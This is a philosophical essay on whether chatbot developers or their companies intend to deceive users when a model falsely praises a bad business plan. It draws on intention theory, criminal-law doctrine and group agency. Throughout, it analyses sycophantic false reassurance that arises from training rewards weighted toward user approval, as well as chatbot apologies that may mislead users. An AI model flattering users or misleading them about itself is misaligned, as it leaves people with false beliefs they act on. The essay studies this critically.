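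### Whose spokesperson is a chatbot?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal. When a station loudspeaker plays "Please mind the gap", or a phone reads out a text from your brother, we can trace the words to a person. Chatbots generate their answers without anyone's direct involvement. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, makes this part of the definition of AI testimony. Williams and Bayne allow that the police department might be a principal, because it uses the machine to speak for it and gives the output "blanket endorsement". They deny that this covers ordinary conversations with off-the-shelf chatbots.

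A chatbot can produce the same sentence for different principals or for none. If our user asks the chatbot to draft a letter telling a bank that the plan is sound, then signs and sends it, the user makes the assertion. If the bank's own chatbot tells a customer what an overdraft costs, the customer can reasonably take this as a statement by the bank. But people who ask a general-purpose chatbot about a business plan don't usually think they are getting the developer's opinion. On Ludwig's account, proxy assertion requires the audience to understand that the speaker represents someone else.

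The objection is weaker when a chatbot describes the service it is part of. When ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word, it made a claim about OpenAI's own product. Such a claim is closer to a company statement than a verdict on an essay would be, but we would still need to know whether OpenAI had authorised its chatbot to make claims of this kind.

Williams and Bayne also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). A thin proxy, such as someone reading out another person's script, is only a conduit. A thick proxy is free to interpret the principal, and so makes its own assertions about what the principal believes. Making these assertions requires beliefs, and makes the proxy accountable if it misrepresents the principal.

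Butlin and Viebahn hold that only something open to sanctions can make assertions. This requires that its audience keep track of its credibility, that it be sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but a bad reputation does it no harm. They think current chatbots fail in the same way because they have no interests.

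Williams and Bayne reject the thin reading because it makes a chatbot too much like a talking clock. This needn't worry someone who thinks the developers are the deceivers, since a mere conduit has no intentions that could compete with theirs. But a conduit needs someone else to supply its words, and nobody at the company wrote "Your plan is sound" or told the chatbot to say it about this plan. A thick proxy could work out what to say for itself, but it would need beliefs and aims to do so. Premise 2, that the model has no intention to mislead, would then be much harder to maintain, since a spokesperson with a mind can deceive the audience without the principal's knowledge.

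Some positions fall in between. Green and Michel's RobotCops have objectives but don't need consciousness or the layered intentions that many philosophers require of speakers. Williams and Bayne classify chatbots as "proto-asserters", comparable in some ways to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what they did today. But these positions also credit the machine with something like beliefs and aims, so they too challenge premise 2.

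### Endorsing a policy without endorsing each answer

The best reply is that a company can endorse a policy of letting its chatbot answer questions, and count the answers as its own, without scripting or endorsing each one. People already do this with human proxies. Someone who gives a friend a power of attorney to sell a house is bound by the friend's signature, and Ludwig accepts that a group can give a spokesperson the authority to commit it to things it did not intend.

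However, a company that lets its chatbot answer questions has not necessarily agreed to stand behind the answers. A library lends books without vouching for their contents, and companies that warn users that their chatbots make mistakes seem to take a similar position. But suppose our company has adopted the stronger policy of treating everything its chatbot outputs as its own statement.

Now suppose the company discovers that its chatbot overpraises business plans and announces that this praise does not represent its views. A week later, the chatbot praises our user's plan. Ludwig holds that principals can disavow statements that exceed the authority they gave a spokesperson. For example, people did not take the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's claim that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons. By the same reasoning, the company has withdrawn its endorsement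 and has not asserted that the plan is sound.

The company could still be deceiving users without asserting anything. If it put the announcement where few people would see it because it wanted users to go on believing the praise, it would intend their false beliefs. Ludwig describes a similar case with a human spokesperson. When Sarah Huckabee Sanders was asked whether Trump rejected Obama's denial of wiretapping, she said that she didn't believe the denial but could not speak for the president. Viewers could take her scepticism as the president's, and he could later disown it.

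Disowning a statement after the user has relied on it changes even less. Ludwig notes that endorsing a proxy's words afterwards does not make it true that the principal intended them all along. Likewise, a company that intended a falsehood cannot undo the intention by apologising. Ludwig also suggests that silence may often count as endorsement, but only if the principal knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to disavow it. A company whose chatbot has millions of conversations will rarely know about any one answer.

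More often, the company has never considered the falsehood, as with our user's plan. Ludwig says we can attribute a spokesperson's words to the principals' intentions only as far as those intentions were definite. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department said on television that the government's first step against Islamic State was to take its leaders and fighters off the battlefield. We can attribute this to the administration because it was the gist of an existing policy. Our company had no view of the plan for its chatbot to express. Under its policy, the company may still be committed to the answer, and we might even say it made a false assertion, but it did not intend the user to believe that this plan was sound.

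If the chatbot had truthfully answered "Your plan will fail", the company's policy of endorsing every answer in advance would have committed it just as much to that answer. So the policy cannot explain why the user received a false one. To intend the falsehood, the company needs a policy that favours false answers, as the designers of the lying RobotCops have.

### Acting through an innocent agent

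In criminal law, a person can commit an offence through someone who is unaware of the crime. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece. A few days later, the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. A jury convicted the mother of murder, and the judges upheld the conviction. Lawyers call people in the position of the nurse and the boy innocent agents.

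The doctrine applies only if the person behind the scenes causes the act and has the state of mind that the offence requires. The person who carries out the act must be innocent, for instance because they do not know the relevant facts or are too young to be criminally responsible. A chatbot is not a person, so a prosecutor might prefer to call it a tool, like the laudanum. The developer would need the same state of mind either way.

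If we grant premise 2, the model counts as innocent. The developers also meet the causal condition if their training produced the false answer. The remaining condition is the developers' state of mind. Deception requires an intention to give users false beliefs that the developers do not share. A crime such as fraud would require more, including dishonesty.

Developers wouldn't need to foresee how the falsehood reached its victim. The mother expected the nurse to give the laudanum, and it made no difference that a child gave it instead. Similarly, developers who train a model to give false reassurance can still be the intenders if that reassurance reaches people through another company's app.

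But courts use the doctrine to attribute an innocent person's act to someone who already has a guilty mind, not to supply a missing intention. If the mother had sincerely believed that the bottle contained medicine, her actions could have led to the same death through the same innocent people, but nobody would have committed murder. Developers who rewarded user satisfaction, believing that it tracked good advice, are like a mother who mistakes laudanum for medicine. They may have been careless, but they did not intend the harm.

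### Being answerable without having intended

If neither the model nor the developers intended the falsehood, perhaps nobody is responsible for it. Löhr discusses this possibility in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starting with an example from Andreas Matthias. An elevator that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned to do, so Matthias concludes that we cannot justly blame the manufacturer. This is a responsibility gap, a situation in which we would normally hold someone responsible but there is no appropriate candidate.

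Löhr argues that speech creates a special kind of gap, because its obligations hold between particular people. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sundays, you in particular can complain to me if it is closed. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon must fix this, because Alexa was only passing on an order. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible. Amazon is responsible for the product, but not for each thing it says. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they do not really speak, and prefers the first option.

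The argument depends heavily on the device continuing to learn in its owner's home, beyond Amazon's control. In our example, the company designed the training in which the chatbot learned to flatter, chose the scores used in that training, and can retrain the chatbot. The company therefore has more control than Löhr's Amazon or Matthias's manufacturer, and there is a stronger case that it should answer for the mistake. Courts have also begun to assign liability. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German court that refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party.

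None of this makes the falsehood intentional. Nickel imagines an airline whose ticketing system misses a recent price rise and sells seats too cheaply. The airline might argue that the sales are not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. A court could accept that the airline never meant to charge those prices and still make it honour the tickets. Similarly, Bart may have to answer to the shop for fireworks he never wanted.

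Löhr notes that a new law can fill a responsibility gap. Suppose such a law makes developers answerable for everything their chatbots say from 1 January, and a chatbot wrongly approves one plan on 31 December and another the next day. The developer has to answer only for the second mistake, although its intentions were the same on both days.

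## Intending a falsehood, foreseeing it and failing to check

Two developers could run the same training and release the same chatbot, but only one might intend to mislead anyone. Premise 4 of the argument for the developer as deceiver is that the developers' intentions have the right content. To assess this premise, we have to separate what developers aim at from what they expect, risk or overlook.

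### One reward and five designers

Suppose the company scores its chatbot's answers with this formula:

reward = *a* × truth + *b* × approval

An automatic fact-checker supplies the truth score, and users' ratings supply the approval score. A designer chooses the weights *a* and *b*. For our user's bad plan, the true answer ("Your plan will fail") scores 1 for truth and 0.4 for approval. The flattering answer ("Your plan is sound") scores 0 for truth and 0.9 for approval. If both weights are 1, the true answer earns 1.4 and the flattering one 0.9, so training favours the true answer.

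The designer then lowers *a* to 0.4 and leaves *b* at 1. The true answer now earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the flattering one still earns 0.9, so training favours flattery. The two answers earn the same when *a* = 0.5, because the true answer gains *a* for being true but earns 0.5 less than the flattering one for approval.

Perhaps the designer made the change because the fact-checker kept marking down correct answers about recent events. If so, the designer wanted better answers about the news, and flattering people who had bad plans did nothing to achieve that. The designer would not have intended the flattery, but may still have foreseen it.

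The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. People cause a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

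Five designers could lower *a* to 0.4 with different states of mind:

| Designer | Reason for lowering *a* | The falsehood is | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Enjoys the thought of users believing nonsense | an end | purpose |
| Mercenary | Users cancel their subscriptions when they learn that their plans are doomed | a means | purpose |
| Knowing | Wants better news answers, and has worked out that flattery will win | a foreseen side effect | knowledge |
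| Gambling | Wants better news answers, and suspects that flattery might win but doesn't check | a risk knowingly run | recklessness, if the risk is bad enough |
| Oblivious | Wants better news answers, and never thinks about flattery | a risk never noticed | negligence, if a reasonable designer would have noticed |

All five designers get the same chatbot, so nobody could tell the designers apart by inspecting the formula. The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so only the malicious and mercenary designers intend the falsehood.

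### Plans and predictions

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a reason for drawing the line there. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. One of the book's examples, quoted at length in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, compares two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. Both expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend their deaths.

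Bratman tests this by looking at what intentions normally do. Someone who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it, so Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. An intention also rules out conflicting plans. If a troop movement would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason not to order it. Finally, an intention guides action, so if the children move, Terror Bomber will change the target. Strategic Bomber's plan does not require any of this.

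The mercenary designer, who wants to keep customers whose plans are doomed, resembles Terror Bomber. This designer will look for praise that those customers find convincing, reject a better fact-checker even if it is free, and lower *a* again if honest answers return. The knowing designer would gladly accept the better fact-checker. A company's emails, experiment logs and rejected proposals could show which its developers did, and would be better evidence than the developers' account of what they intended.

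Not everyone agrees that expected side effects are unintended. Jeremy Bentham called them "obliquely" intentional. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, takes a middle position. He says we do not intend an expected side effect, but we do bring it about *intentionally* if it gave us a reason not to act. He gives the example of Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Even if Barrett was certain that people would die, Duff says, he did not intend to kill them, because his plan would not have failed if everyone had survived. But if he was certain, he did kill them intentionally, because the expected deaths were a reason not to set off the bomb. By contrast, someone who crosses a snowy lawn does not mark the snow intentionally unless there was a reason to leave it unmarked.

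By this standard the knowing designer misleads users intentionally, because the prospect of misleading people is a strong reason not to lower *a*. The designer would then count as deceiving them, since we defined deception as *intentionally* causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. But Duff's broad sense of "intentionally" makes this definition cover too much. A health agency that publishes accurate figures may be certain that some readers will misunderstand them. That is a reason against publishing, but the agency does not deceive those readers. The narrower sense also fits premise 1 better, because that premise requires an intention that explains the misrepresentation. The knowing designer lowered *a* to improve answers about the news, not to mislead anyone.

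Even so, the designer who foresaw the false answers can't treat them as something that merely happened. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes a father who has to choose between a job interview and picking up his child from school. He decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child at school as a prediction and not as part of his decision. Rozeboom considers this irrational because if we weigh a bad side effect and go ahead, we should regard ourselves as having decided to accept it, even though we do not intend it.

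Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues that we always intend one thing rather than another. Perhaps the knowing designer intends flattery rather than more mistakes about the news, without intending the flattery as such. That is a reason to hold the designer responsible for the trade-off, but it does not show that the designer wanted anyone to believe the flattery.

### Would the developers restore the falsehood?

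To help identify what the developers intended, we can ask whether they would have changed the training to restore the falsehood if the outputs had turned out truthful. This counterfactual test relies on the same idea as Duff's verdict on Barrett, that an action at least partly fails if it does not produce what the agent intended.

Suppose users value candour more than the company expected, and the true answer scores 0.6 for approval instead of 0.4. With *a* at 0.4, the true answer now earns 1.0 and beats the flattering answer's 0.9. The knowing designer is relieved, because the answers about news are still better and the flattery has gone. The mercenary designer is not, because people with doomed plans still cancel their subscriptions when told the truth, even if they appreciate the candour. This designer could bring the flattery back by lowering *a* to 0.2, since the true answer would then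 earn only 0.8.

When we imagine the change, we must keep the developers' goals and circumstances the same. Otherwise, a mercenary designer might leave truthful outputs alone because retraining has become expensive or a journalist has started asking questions. We also need to know a good deal about what the developers believe. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, complains that the story of the two bombers leaves out the pilots' beliefs. If both believe the same things about what killing the children would achieve, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to kill them.

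Mixed motives raise a similar problem. A designer might lower *a* to improve answers about the news and also be pleased that flattered users will keep paying. The designer can welcome the flattery without aiming at it, but if they would not have made the change without the extra income, the flattery was part of their plan.

The test also misses white lies. Suppose Nina thinks her friend sings badly but says "You sing beautifully" to cheer him up. If his singing turned out beautiful, Nina would be delighted and would do nothing to spoil it. She still deceived him, because she meant him to believe something she did not believe. Similarly, a designer might lower *a* to keep users cheerful, knowing that many of their plans are bad and that praise cheers people up only if they believe it.

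If the developers would have restored the falsehood, they intended it. If not, we must also ask whether their own plan would have failed had users with bad plans seen through the praise. It would have failed for the designer who wants to keep everyone cheerful, but the knowing designer would be glad that nobody was fooled. The *Model Penal Code* treats white lies similarly. If the falsity of the praise counts as a circumstance in which the designer acts, awareness of it is enough for purpose, and only the result, the user's belief, has to be the designer's conscious object.

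### Approval and flattery

One objection is that developers who reward approval cannot call flattery a side effect, because flattery is too closely connected to approval. This is a version of the closeness problem, which Delaney (2006) illustrates in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* with two safe-crackers trapped in a vault. A fat man is blocking the airway, and they decide to dismember him. They might say that they intended only to get air, and that his death was a side effect because it did nothing to clear the airway. Delaney thinks that dismembering a man and killing him are too closely linked for this excuse to work, but admits that nobody has found a precise standard for when two effects are too close.

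A loose standard would also have problems. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) gives the example of someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is a flame-thrower. According to the paper, the defender plausibly intends to incapacitate the attacker and not to kill, despite knowing that the attacker will die.

Duff discusses the case of Steane, who was trapped in Germany with his family at the start of the Second World War and made radio broadcasts for the Germans because they threatened him and his family. After the war a court convicted him of acting "with intent to assist the enemy". The appeal court overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family. Critics replied that broadcasting for the enemy simply is assisting the enemy. Otherwise, someone who did it for money could say they intended only to get paid. Developers who say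 they only wanted good ratings seem to be making much the same argument as the paid broadcaster.

However, the paid broadcaster can earn the money only by doing the enemy's work, whereas a chatbot can win approval by telling the truth. If a user's plan is good, "Your plan is sound" scores 1 for truth and perhaps 0.9 for approval. Even with *a* at 0.4, it scores 1.3 in total, compared with 0.9 when the plan is bad. Duff tentatively suggests that two effects are inseparable if one cannot occur without the other. By that standard, approval and falsehood are separable, because a chatbot can win approval without a falsehood whenever the plan is good.

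This reply depends on who the users are. The company might offer its chatbot only to people whose plans a competent bank has just rejected, so that nearly every approving answer is false. Duff thinks someone who bombs a whole town to destroy a factory intends to kill the town's civilians, because the bomber does not aim at the factory as distinct from the town. Similarly, a company that rewarded approval from these users could hardly claim to aim at welcome truths as distinct from welcome falsehoods.

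### Choosing not to find out

Developers can also avoid knowing what their training has done. Suppose a designer suspects that the new weight has made the chatbot flatter people. A routine test would show whether it has, but the designer cancels the test to be able to say later that nobody knew. It would be odd if this wilful ignorance put the designer in a better position than a colleague who ran the test and released the chatbot anyway.

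The *Model Penal Code* has a rule that deals with this. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Once training is over, the chatbot's tendency to flatter is a fact of this kind, so the suspicious designer counts as knowing about it. Someone who skipped the test to save time, sincerely believing that the chatbot was honest, does not. (If one employee knows the result and another makes the decision, we also have to ask what the company knows.)

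But the rule supplies only knowledge, not purpose. Cancelling the test shows that the designer intended to stay ignorant, which is different from intending to mislead users. People sometimes avoid the doctor because they fear what they will hear, not because they want to be ill. The counterfactual test still applies, and the question is whether the designer would put the flattery back if a colleague ran the cancelled test and removed it.

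We could also ask what the designer would have done if the test had gone ahead and shown that flattery was certain. One designer might have raised *a* to 0.6, at which the true answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9, while another might have released the chatbot unchanged. Duff raises the same question about Barrett, who might have thought the deaths probable but would have called off the explosion if he had been certain of them. Duff leaves open whether this should reduce Barrett's responsibility. Whether or not Barrett would have called off the explosion, he did not plan the deaths, and the designer who would have raised *a* did not plan the flattery.

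### Intentions that cover no particular statement

The developers never saw our user's plan, but we have already seen that people can intend general policies as well as particular acts. A purpose such as "reassure users if their plans are bad" can arguably count as an intention to mislead this user, even though it is conditional. The *Model Penal Code* treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. For example, a burglar who enters a house to steal jewellery if there is any still has the purpose of stealing. The user's plan was bad, so it met the designer's condition.

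Knowledge can be general too. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. The manufacturer does not intend these deaths and does not need to know who will die. The knowing designer likewise knows that some users will form false beliefs about their plans, without knowing which users or which plans.

### Indifference to truth

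Some developers may neither want falsehoods nor care much about avoiding them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes speakers with this attitude. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people of a town make it a wonderful place. The politician does not know or care whether this is true, or whether the audience believes it, as long as the audience thinks the politician is sincere. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that bullshitters try to deceive us about what they are up to, though they may not intend to deceive us about the facts or about what they believe.

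The reward formula can show the difference between lying and indifference. A designer who wanted falsehood for its own sake could make *a*, the weight on truth, negative. An indifferent designer could set it to 0, so that the true answer would earn 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The training in Liang and colleagues' shop simulation in effect set *a* to 0 by rewarding only customers' satisfaction. But a weight of 0 does not prove indifference, because the designer might care about truth and have no reliable way to measure it, or, like those researchers, might be studying what happens when training ignores it.

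The title of the Language Log post comes from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They call text "soft bullshit" if its producer is indifferent to its truth but does not intend to mislead anyone about that indifference. "Hard bullshit" requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions, and so does not intend to convey truths, or has intentions that come from training it to produce convincing text.

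Their more controversial claim is that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit because of its design. Its main function is to imitate human speech, and its developers refined it through a process much like artificial selection. Philosophers have often tried to explain intentions as functions that arise by selection. If ChatGPT's function amounts to an intention, they argue, it is an intention to pass as a speaker with beliefs and aims of its own. They add that even if the program intends nothing, its creators and users undoubtedly have intentions, and someone involved is trying to deceive readers about whether it is such a speaker.

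Fisher doubts that the argument works even for soft bullshit. Indifference may itself be an attitude, and a system without intentions may not be a speaker. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it is not telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not require a mind, under which a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true.

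Fisher argues that models can bullshit in this sense but don't have to. In October 2023, when asked about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, ChatGPT gave a detailed story about the accident. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of such an event. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers. If so, indifference to truth is not built into every chatbot, and developers can address it.

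Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, objects that the argument has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and turns instead to philosophical theories of what artefacts are for. The step from function to intention looks weak, because developers can design a chatbot to write like a person without wanting anyone to mistake it for one, just as a flight simulator can imitate flying without fooling the pilot.

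Hicks, Humphries and Slater also warn in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, that attributing agency to these programs may shift blame away from their users and programmers. Their warning gives them a reason to prefer the version of their argument in which people supply the intention.

Showing that a developer intended a falsehood requires evidence about what particular people wanted. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz report telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that "Your trust is important to me". Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot really apologise, and compare such replies to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. Nobody thinks the recording feels sorry, but Copilot's reply responds to the particular complaint,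 so some users might believe that it cares. If Microsoft wanted them to believe this but did not believe it itself, the reply was an attempt to deceive them about Copilot, though not about the subject of its other answers. It was not an attempt to deceive them if Microsoft only wanted a polite product.

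## Group agency: whether a laboratory can intend what no employee intends

Whether Copilot's apology was an attempt to deceive depended on what Microsoft wanted. But it is not obvious that a company can want anything, or that what it wants is just what its employees want. This affects premise 3 of the argument for the developer as deceiver, which lets the intention belong either to the developers or to their laboratory as a group. The laboratory may have meant to mislead our user even if none of the developers did.

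### Many contributors and no intender

Many people besides the designer of the reward formula could have helped to produce the answer "Your plan is sound".

Suppose a paid rater compared two answers to someone else's bad business plan, couldn't tell that the plan was bad, and preferred the warmer, better-written one. An earlier user believed the chatbot's praise and clicked the approval button. The designer lowered the weight on truth to improve answers about the news. A tester confirmed that those answers had improved, but had no test for business advice. An executive saw better news answers and happier users, and approved the release. They all had ordinary reasons, and none aimed to give anyone a false belief.

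List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. Our executive authorised the chatbot, and the designer and the tester helped design it. The rater and the earlier user are harder to place, because they contributed to the result without knowing it, and the user doesn't work for the company. None of List's roles requires an intention to mislead, so the executive can be partly responsible for the false answer without having intended it.

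Everyone's shares of responsibility can add up to less than the harm seems to warrant. List gives Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit. Theorists of group agency often conclude that we should hold the company itself responsible. But nobody thinks the company intended the ship to sink, only that it was sloppy. To show that our company intended to mislead its users, we need a theory on which a group can have aims.

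### What makes a group an agent

List sets out three conditions for agency, building on earlier work with Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, I believe there is tea in the kitchen and I want some, so I go there.

List's argument that some groups are agents starts from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents with goals, and some theorists of international relations do the same for states. List argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, much as we believe in electromagnetic fields because explanations in physics depend on them. Not every group is an agent on this test. Pedestrians on a street are not, and workers who strike together usually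 remain separate agents who cooperate.

A laboratory looks like a good candidate for group agency. Its test results and forecasts represent how things are, its targets and budgets represent what it is trying to achieve, and its staff act on both. But in the case of the rater, the tester and the executive, the company's targets were better news answers and happier users. Nothing in the company represented false beliefs about business plans as a goal, so even if the company is an agent, it did not intend the falsehood any more than those three people did.

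### Three managers and a vote

Group agency does more for the argument if a group can hold attitudes that its members lack. Pettit's *discursive dilemma* is the best-known reason for thinking that it can. Suppose three managers are assessing an update to the chatbot. They agree that shipping it deceives users if, and only if, it makes the model say what it represents as false and users will believe what it says. (They use "deceives" loosely, without requiring an intention.)

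| Manager | The update makes the model say what it represents as false | Users will believe it | So shipping it deceives users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority is not. Two out of three accept each premise, and two out of three reject the conclusion.

Under a premise-based procedure, the managers vote on the premises and the company accepts whatever follows from the results. The company then believes that shipping the update deceives users, although only A believes this. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the conclusion, and the company believes that shipping the update does not deceive users. The managers' opinions are the same in both cases, so what the company believes depends partly on its voting procedure.

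Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma and is bound to resolve it by reasoning as a group. He regards groups that do so as intentional subjects. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it puzzling how the members of such a group could undertake to reason collectively without already being an agent, since that undertaking is what makes them one.

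So far the managers have given the company only a belief. If the company accepts that the update deceives users but ships it to improve the news answers, it is like the knowing designer, who foresaw the flattery but did not aim at it. For the company to have an intention, the managers must vote on what to do.

A case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) discusses, shows how they could adopt a plan that none of them accepts. The three directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is harmful, but one thinks it causes only emphysema, another only lung cancer, and another only heart disease. For each disease, a majority denies that smoking causes it. Under a premise-based procedure, the company believes that smoking is safe, which no director believes. Our managers could vote in the same pattern:

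| Manager | We must keep more customers, whatever it takes | False reassurance would keep them | Nothing else would | So we should train the model to reassure users falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every premise passes, so a premise-based procedure commits the company to training the model to reassure users falsely. All three managers reject that plan.

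A line in the minutes is not enough to give the company an intention. By Bratman's tests, it would have one if a product team tested different kinds of reassurance, kept those that customers believed, and rejected a better fact-checker. But then the team's members would themselves be aiming at false reassurance, at least while they were at work. It is easy to describe a laboratory that intends what no manager intends. For it to intend what no *employee* intends, it would have to divide the work so finely that each team saw only a harmless target, such as fewer cancellations, while the teams together kept pursuing false reassurance despite obstacles. I know of no such company, but List's three conditions don't rule it out.

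Another problem is that people who can see where a vote is heading may not vote for what they believe. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is just a fiction. In a related paper, Moen denies that treating groups as agents helps us predict and explain what they do, and argues that List and Pettit do not fully appreciate how members interact strategically. In our first vote, B thinks that the update makes the model say false things but that nobody will be fooled. Under the premise-based procedure, B can prevent what B considers the wrong conclusion by voting "no" on whether the model will say false things. That premise now fails by two votes to one, and the company no longer accepts that the update deceives users. We would explain this change by what B wanted, not by anything the company thought.

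Yes-or-no votes also hide how confident people are. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* changes the tobacco board into a health committee whose members believe something only if they are more than 95% sure of it. Each member is 99% sure that smoking does not cause two of three diseases, but only 93% sure about the third, which differs from member to member. For each disease, the committee's average confidence that smoking does not cause it is 97%. If the committee treats the three risks as independent, its confidence that smoking causes none of them is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, which is too low for belief. But the premise-based procedure implies that the committee believes smoking is safe. A laboratory that records only its managers' votes could in the same way acquire beliefs that its evidence does not support.

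### Published policy and actual incentives

Suppose our company has published a policy against flattering users. It also pays its product team a bonus when ratings rise, and it has twice rejected a more candid version of the chatbot because ratings fell in trials. Theories of group intention differ on which of these facts determine what the company intends.

Peter French, one of the first philosophers to defend corporate intentions, locates them in a company's *corporate internal decision structure*, which consists of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. The policy against flattery expresses what the company intends if the right people adopted it in the right way, but the same is true of the bonus scheme. This account has difficulty with companies that break their own rules. If a company's charter defines what counts as its action and requires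 it to obey the law, the company can never act illegally. If the structure instead describes how people in the company really make decisions, we can no longer use it to determine which of those decisions they had the authority to make.

Margaret Gilbert holds that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to it, as Hyska (2023) explains in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*. They must each have openly expressed willingness to be committed, and they must all know this. Staff who publicly sign up to a policy against flattery could meet this condition. They would share an aim of keeping users misinformed only if someone proposed it and the others openly agreed. Employees could therefore prevent a deceptive aim from becoming the company's by never mentioning it to each other.

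For Bratman, people share an intention only if, among other things, each of them has it. A document or bonus scheme cannot create a shared intention unless people intend what it prescribes or rewards. The rater, the tester and the executive did not intend to mislead anyone, so they did not share an intention to mislead.

Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, argues that only individuals are agents. The sentence "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one or that we built one together. On Ludwig's analysis, the second meaning is that there was a single event of building a boat and each of us, but nobody else, was an agent of it, so the group is not an additional agent. Institutions seem harder to analyse this way because their members change. In 1954, for example, the US Supreme Court reversed a ruling it had made in 1896, when all its members were different. Ludwig answers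 that "the Supreme Court" is a description that picks out different people at different times.

Ludwig also allows that people can do something together that none of them intended. If they set out to build a tree house but pick up the wrong plans, they may build a boat. Likewise, "The laboratory misled its users" could be true even if no employee intended to mislead them. On this view, the policy and the bonus scheme matter only as evidence of what particular people intended.

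List and Pettit's account gives more weight to the incentives. A state of the company is one of its goals if it guides what the company does. In our example, the bonus scheme guides decisions about the chatbot and the policy does not. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio 2022) similarly holds that a group's *ethos*, which includes its goals, commitments and customs, shows in what it does as well as what it states. For instance, a stationery company that has never sold a controversial design may believe that cute is better than political, even if nobody has ever discussed it.

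Public statements still matter. Pettit has more recently listed five elements of group agency, including authorising a voice for the group and having a capacity for commitment. By publishing the policy, our company may have committed itself to candour. But people can commit themselves to something without intending to do it, and presumably companies can too. The published policy doesn't settle what the company intends, because a company can't change its intentions just by issuing a press release.

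The incentives are better evidence of what our company intends, but they do not show that it intends to mislead. The bonus scheme rewards high ratings, which true answers can also earn. Ratings for the candid chatbot might have fallen because it was rude, or because users learned that their plans were bad. If the company knew that ratings fell because users learned the truth, and rejected the chatbot to keep the truth from them, then keeping users misinformed was its means of keeping ratings high. The minutes of the meeting where it rejected the candid version would be better evidence than either the policy or the bonus scheme.

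### When a group lies

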